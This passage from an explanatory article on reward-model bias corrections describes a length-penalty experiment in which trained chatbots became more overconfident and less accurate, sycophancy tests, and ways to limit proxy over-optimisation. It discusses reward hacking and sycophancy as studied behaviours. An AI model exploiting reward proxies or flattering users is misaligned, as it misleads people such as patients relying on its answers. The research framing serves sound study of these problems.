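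Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the ranking of answers stays the same, but the KL penalty becomes twice as strong relative to the reward, so training produces a different chatbot. Corrections often change the spread of scores, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread before and after correction.

The proof shows that audit scores can't guarantee success, but they may still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. The proof also relies on audit outputs that come from a source other than the model being trained. In the example, a developer who measured the correlations in the base model's own answers could have predicted both changes. Such predictions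 would be harder under strong optimisation, which favours outputs too rare to appear in a sample.

Under a second theorem, the developer can always identify the outcome by measuring true quality and every listed spurious feature in the outputs of both trained chatbots. This follows almost directly, because the outcomes are defined by those measurements. In practice, the developer has to train or select with both versions of the reward, check more than the targeted feature, and measure true quality, which the proxy was meant to avoid. A feature missing from the list could still have changed.

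The classification also counts any change in another spurious feature as redirection, even a welcome one. If length and confidence correlated at 0.5 instead of −0.5, the correction would make the chatbot less overconfident, but even if quality also improved, the result would still count as a contaminated success. A developer should therefore check the direction of each change as well as the label.

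### An experiment with a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, with four answers per prompt. The length penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. At each penalty strength, they trained four chatbots with different random seeds for 600 steps each.

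They then tested the chatbots on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which asks for free-form answers. For each TriviaQA question, the chatbot also gave a probability that its answer was right.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | **170** |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
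| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | **41%** |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | **84%** |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The stronger penalty shortened answers by a sixth and lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 15 points. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen no problem. The chatbots trained without a penalty stayed close to the original model, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the damage. With the weaker penalty, most of the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to be statistically clear.

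Lamparth and colleagues call this harmful bias substitution from length to confidence. They argue that reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, and hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it further. This is plausible, but stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. Most of the new overconfidence comes from chatbots making more mistakes while stating much the same confidence. The researchers didn't test whether the reward for confidence drove the change, so part of it could be overcorrection.

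The results also varied considerably between runs, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for accuracy at the strongest penalty. The experiment used one chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single language model graded all the TriviaQA answers.

Sycophancy did not clearly change. When the researchers asked "Are you sure?" after correct answers, the chatbots switched to a wrong answer 58% of the time if trained with no penalty, 65% with the weaker penalty and 60% with the stronger one. The original model already did so 65% of the time, which left limited room for an increase.

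Length and agreement may still be linked in other settings. In a separate analysis, Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict. Answers that took the person's side were 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A developer who picked the shortest answers to such questions would tend to pick those that wrongly reassured people.

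### What published corrections have shown

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. By their standard, none reported enough evidence to show that a mitigation had succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. These five include the calibration method and the internal edit, whose failures appeared only in the new tests. Another 12 reported that the optimised outputs had improved, but did not measure a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of optimised outputs. None of the 30 measured how confident the optimised outputs were.

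This is a strict standard, and a correction can fall short of it and still succeed. The 12 works with better outputs may include many real successes. A correction can be worthwhile even if it increases another feature, since a patient would probably accept slightly more formatting to get more accurate answers.

The chatbot trained on counterfactual pairs may well be a real success, since it won more often with much shorter answers. To answer the criticism, Kim and colleagues would need to use an answer key or experts to show that those answers were also at least as accurate, because a win-rate judge may reward confident mistakes. They would also need to compare the confidence, agreement, tone and formatting of the chatbots trained with and without the correction. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating such a comparison with at least two base models from different families, because the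 same correction can help one model and harm another.

If quality falls, the developer can try removing only part of the feature's influence, such as a quarter, half or three-quarters. If one of these versions beats the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried information about quality, and the developer should keep its influence or find a better way to measure that information.

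### Limiting selection instead

A developer who can't repair a proxy can rely on it less, most simply by stopping optimisation early. In the earlier example, where quality rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, about 16 drafts is best, but any number from 8 to 32 gives at least 96% of the maximum gain. The stopping point therefore doesn't need to be exact, although the developer can't find it from the proxy score. PACE can help, but so far only for very weak selection.

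Stopping early limits the harm from bias substitution but does not remove it. In the example with length, confidence and accuracy, doubling the KL penalty halves every change. The correction then raises confidence by 0.125 instead of 0.25 and lowers accuracy by 0.075 instead of 0.15, but training also improves accuracy over the base model by only half as much.

Mixing random drafts into the set that people rate lets a developer measure the effect of selection. If the developer can afford 1,000 ratings, with a standard deviation of 1, and spends 900 on selected drafts and 100 on random ones, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 0.21. This is small enough to confirm a gain of 0.5 but not one of 0.1. An even split reduces the margin to 0.12. Paid raters can judge the random drafts, so no patient has to receive one.

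The same comparison of random and selected drafts can show whether another feature has taken the removed one's place. A program can count words, lists and hedging phrases in thousands of drafts of each kind without any ratings. If the selected drafts hedge much less, the developer knows to have experts check the confident ones. The method is limited by the raters' skill, because random drafts can't reveal an error that the raters miss.

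After enough training, the chatbot's answers may differ so much from the ones people originally rated that the proxy is no longer reliable. The developer can then collect new ratings on the chatbot's current answers and retrain the reward model. This directly addresses the gap between the audit distribution and the policy-induced distribution, because the newly rated answers come from the policy-induced distribution. It can also correct for features that nobody thought to list, if raters notice their effects.

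Each round adds less benefit than the one before. By Gao and colleagues' formula, going from 8 rounds to 16 adds only as much as going from 1 to 2. Since a doctor's time is expensive, the developer may do better to retrain when the gap in quality between selected and random drafts starts to shrink, rather than on a fixed schedule.

Who provides the new ratings matters more than how many there are. If patients trust confident answers about their liver tests, training on another thousand of their ratings will make the reward model score confident answers even higher. Ratings from doctors with enough time to check the answers could correct this.
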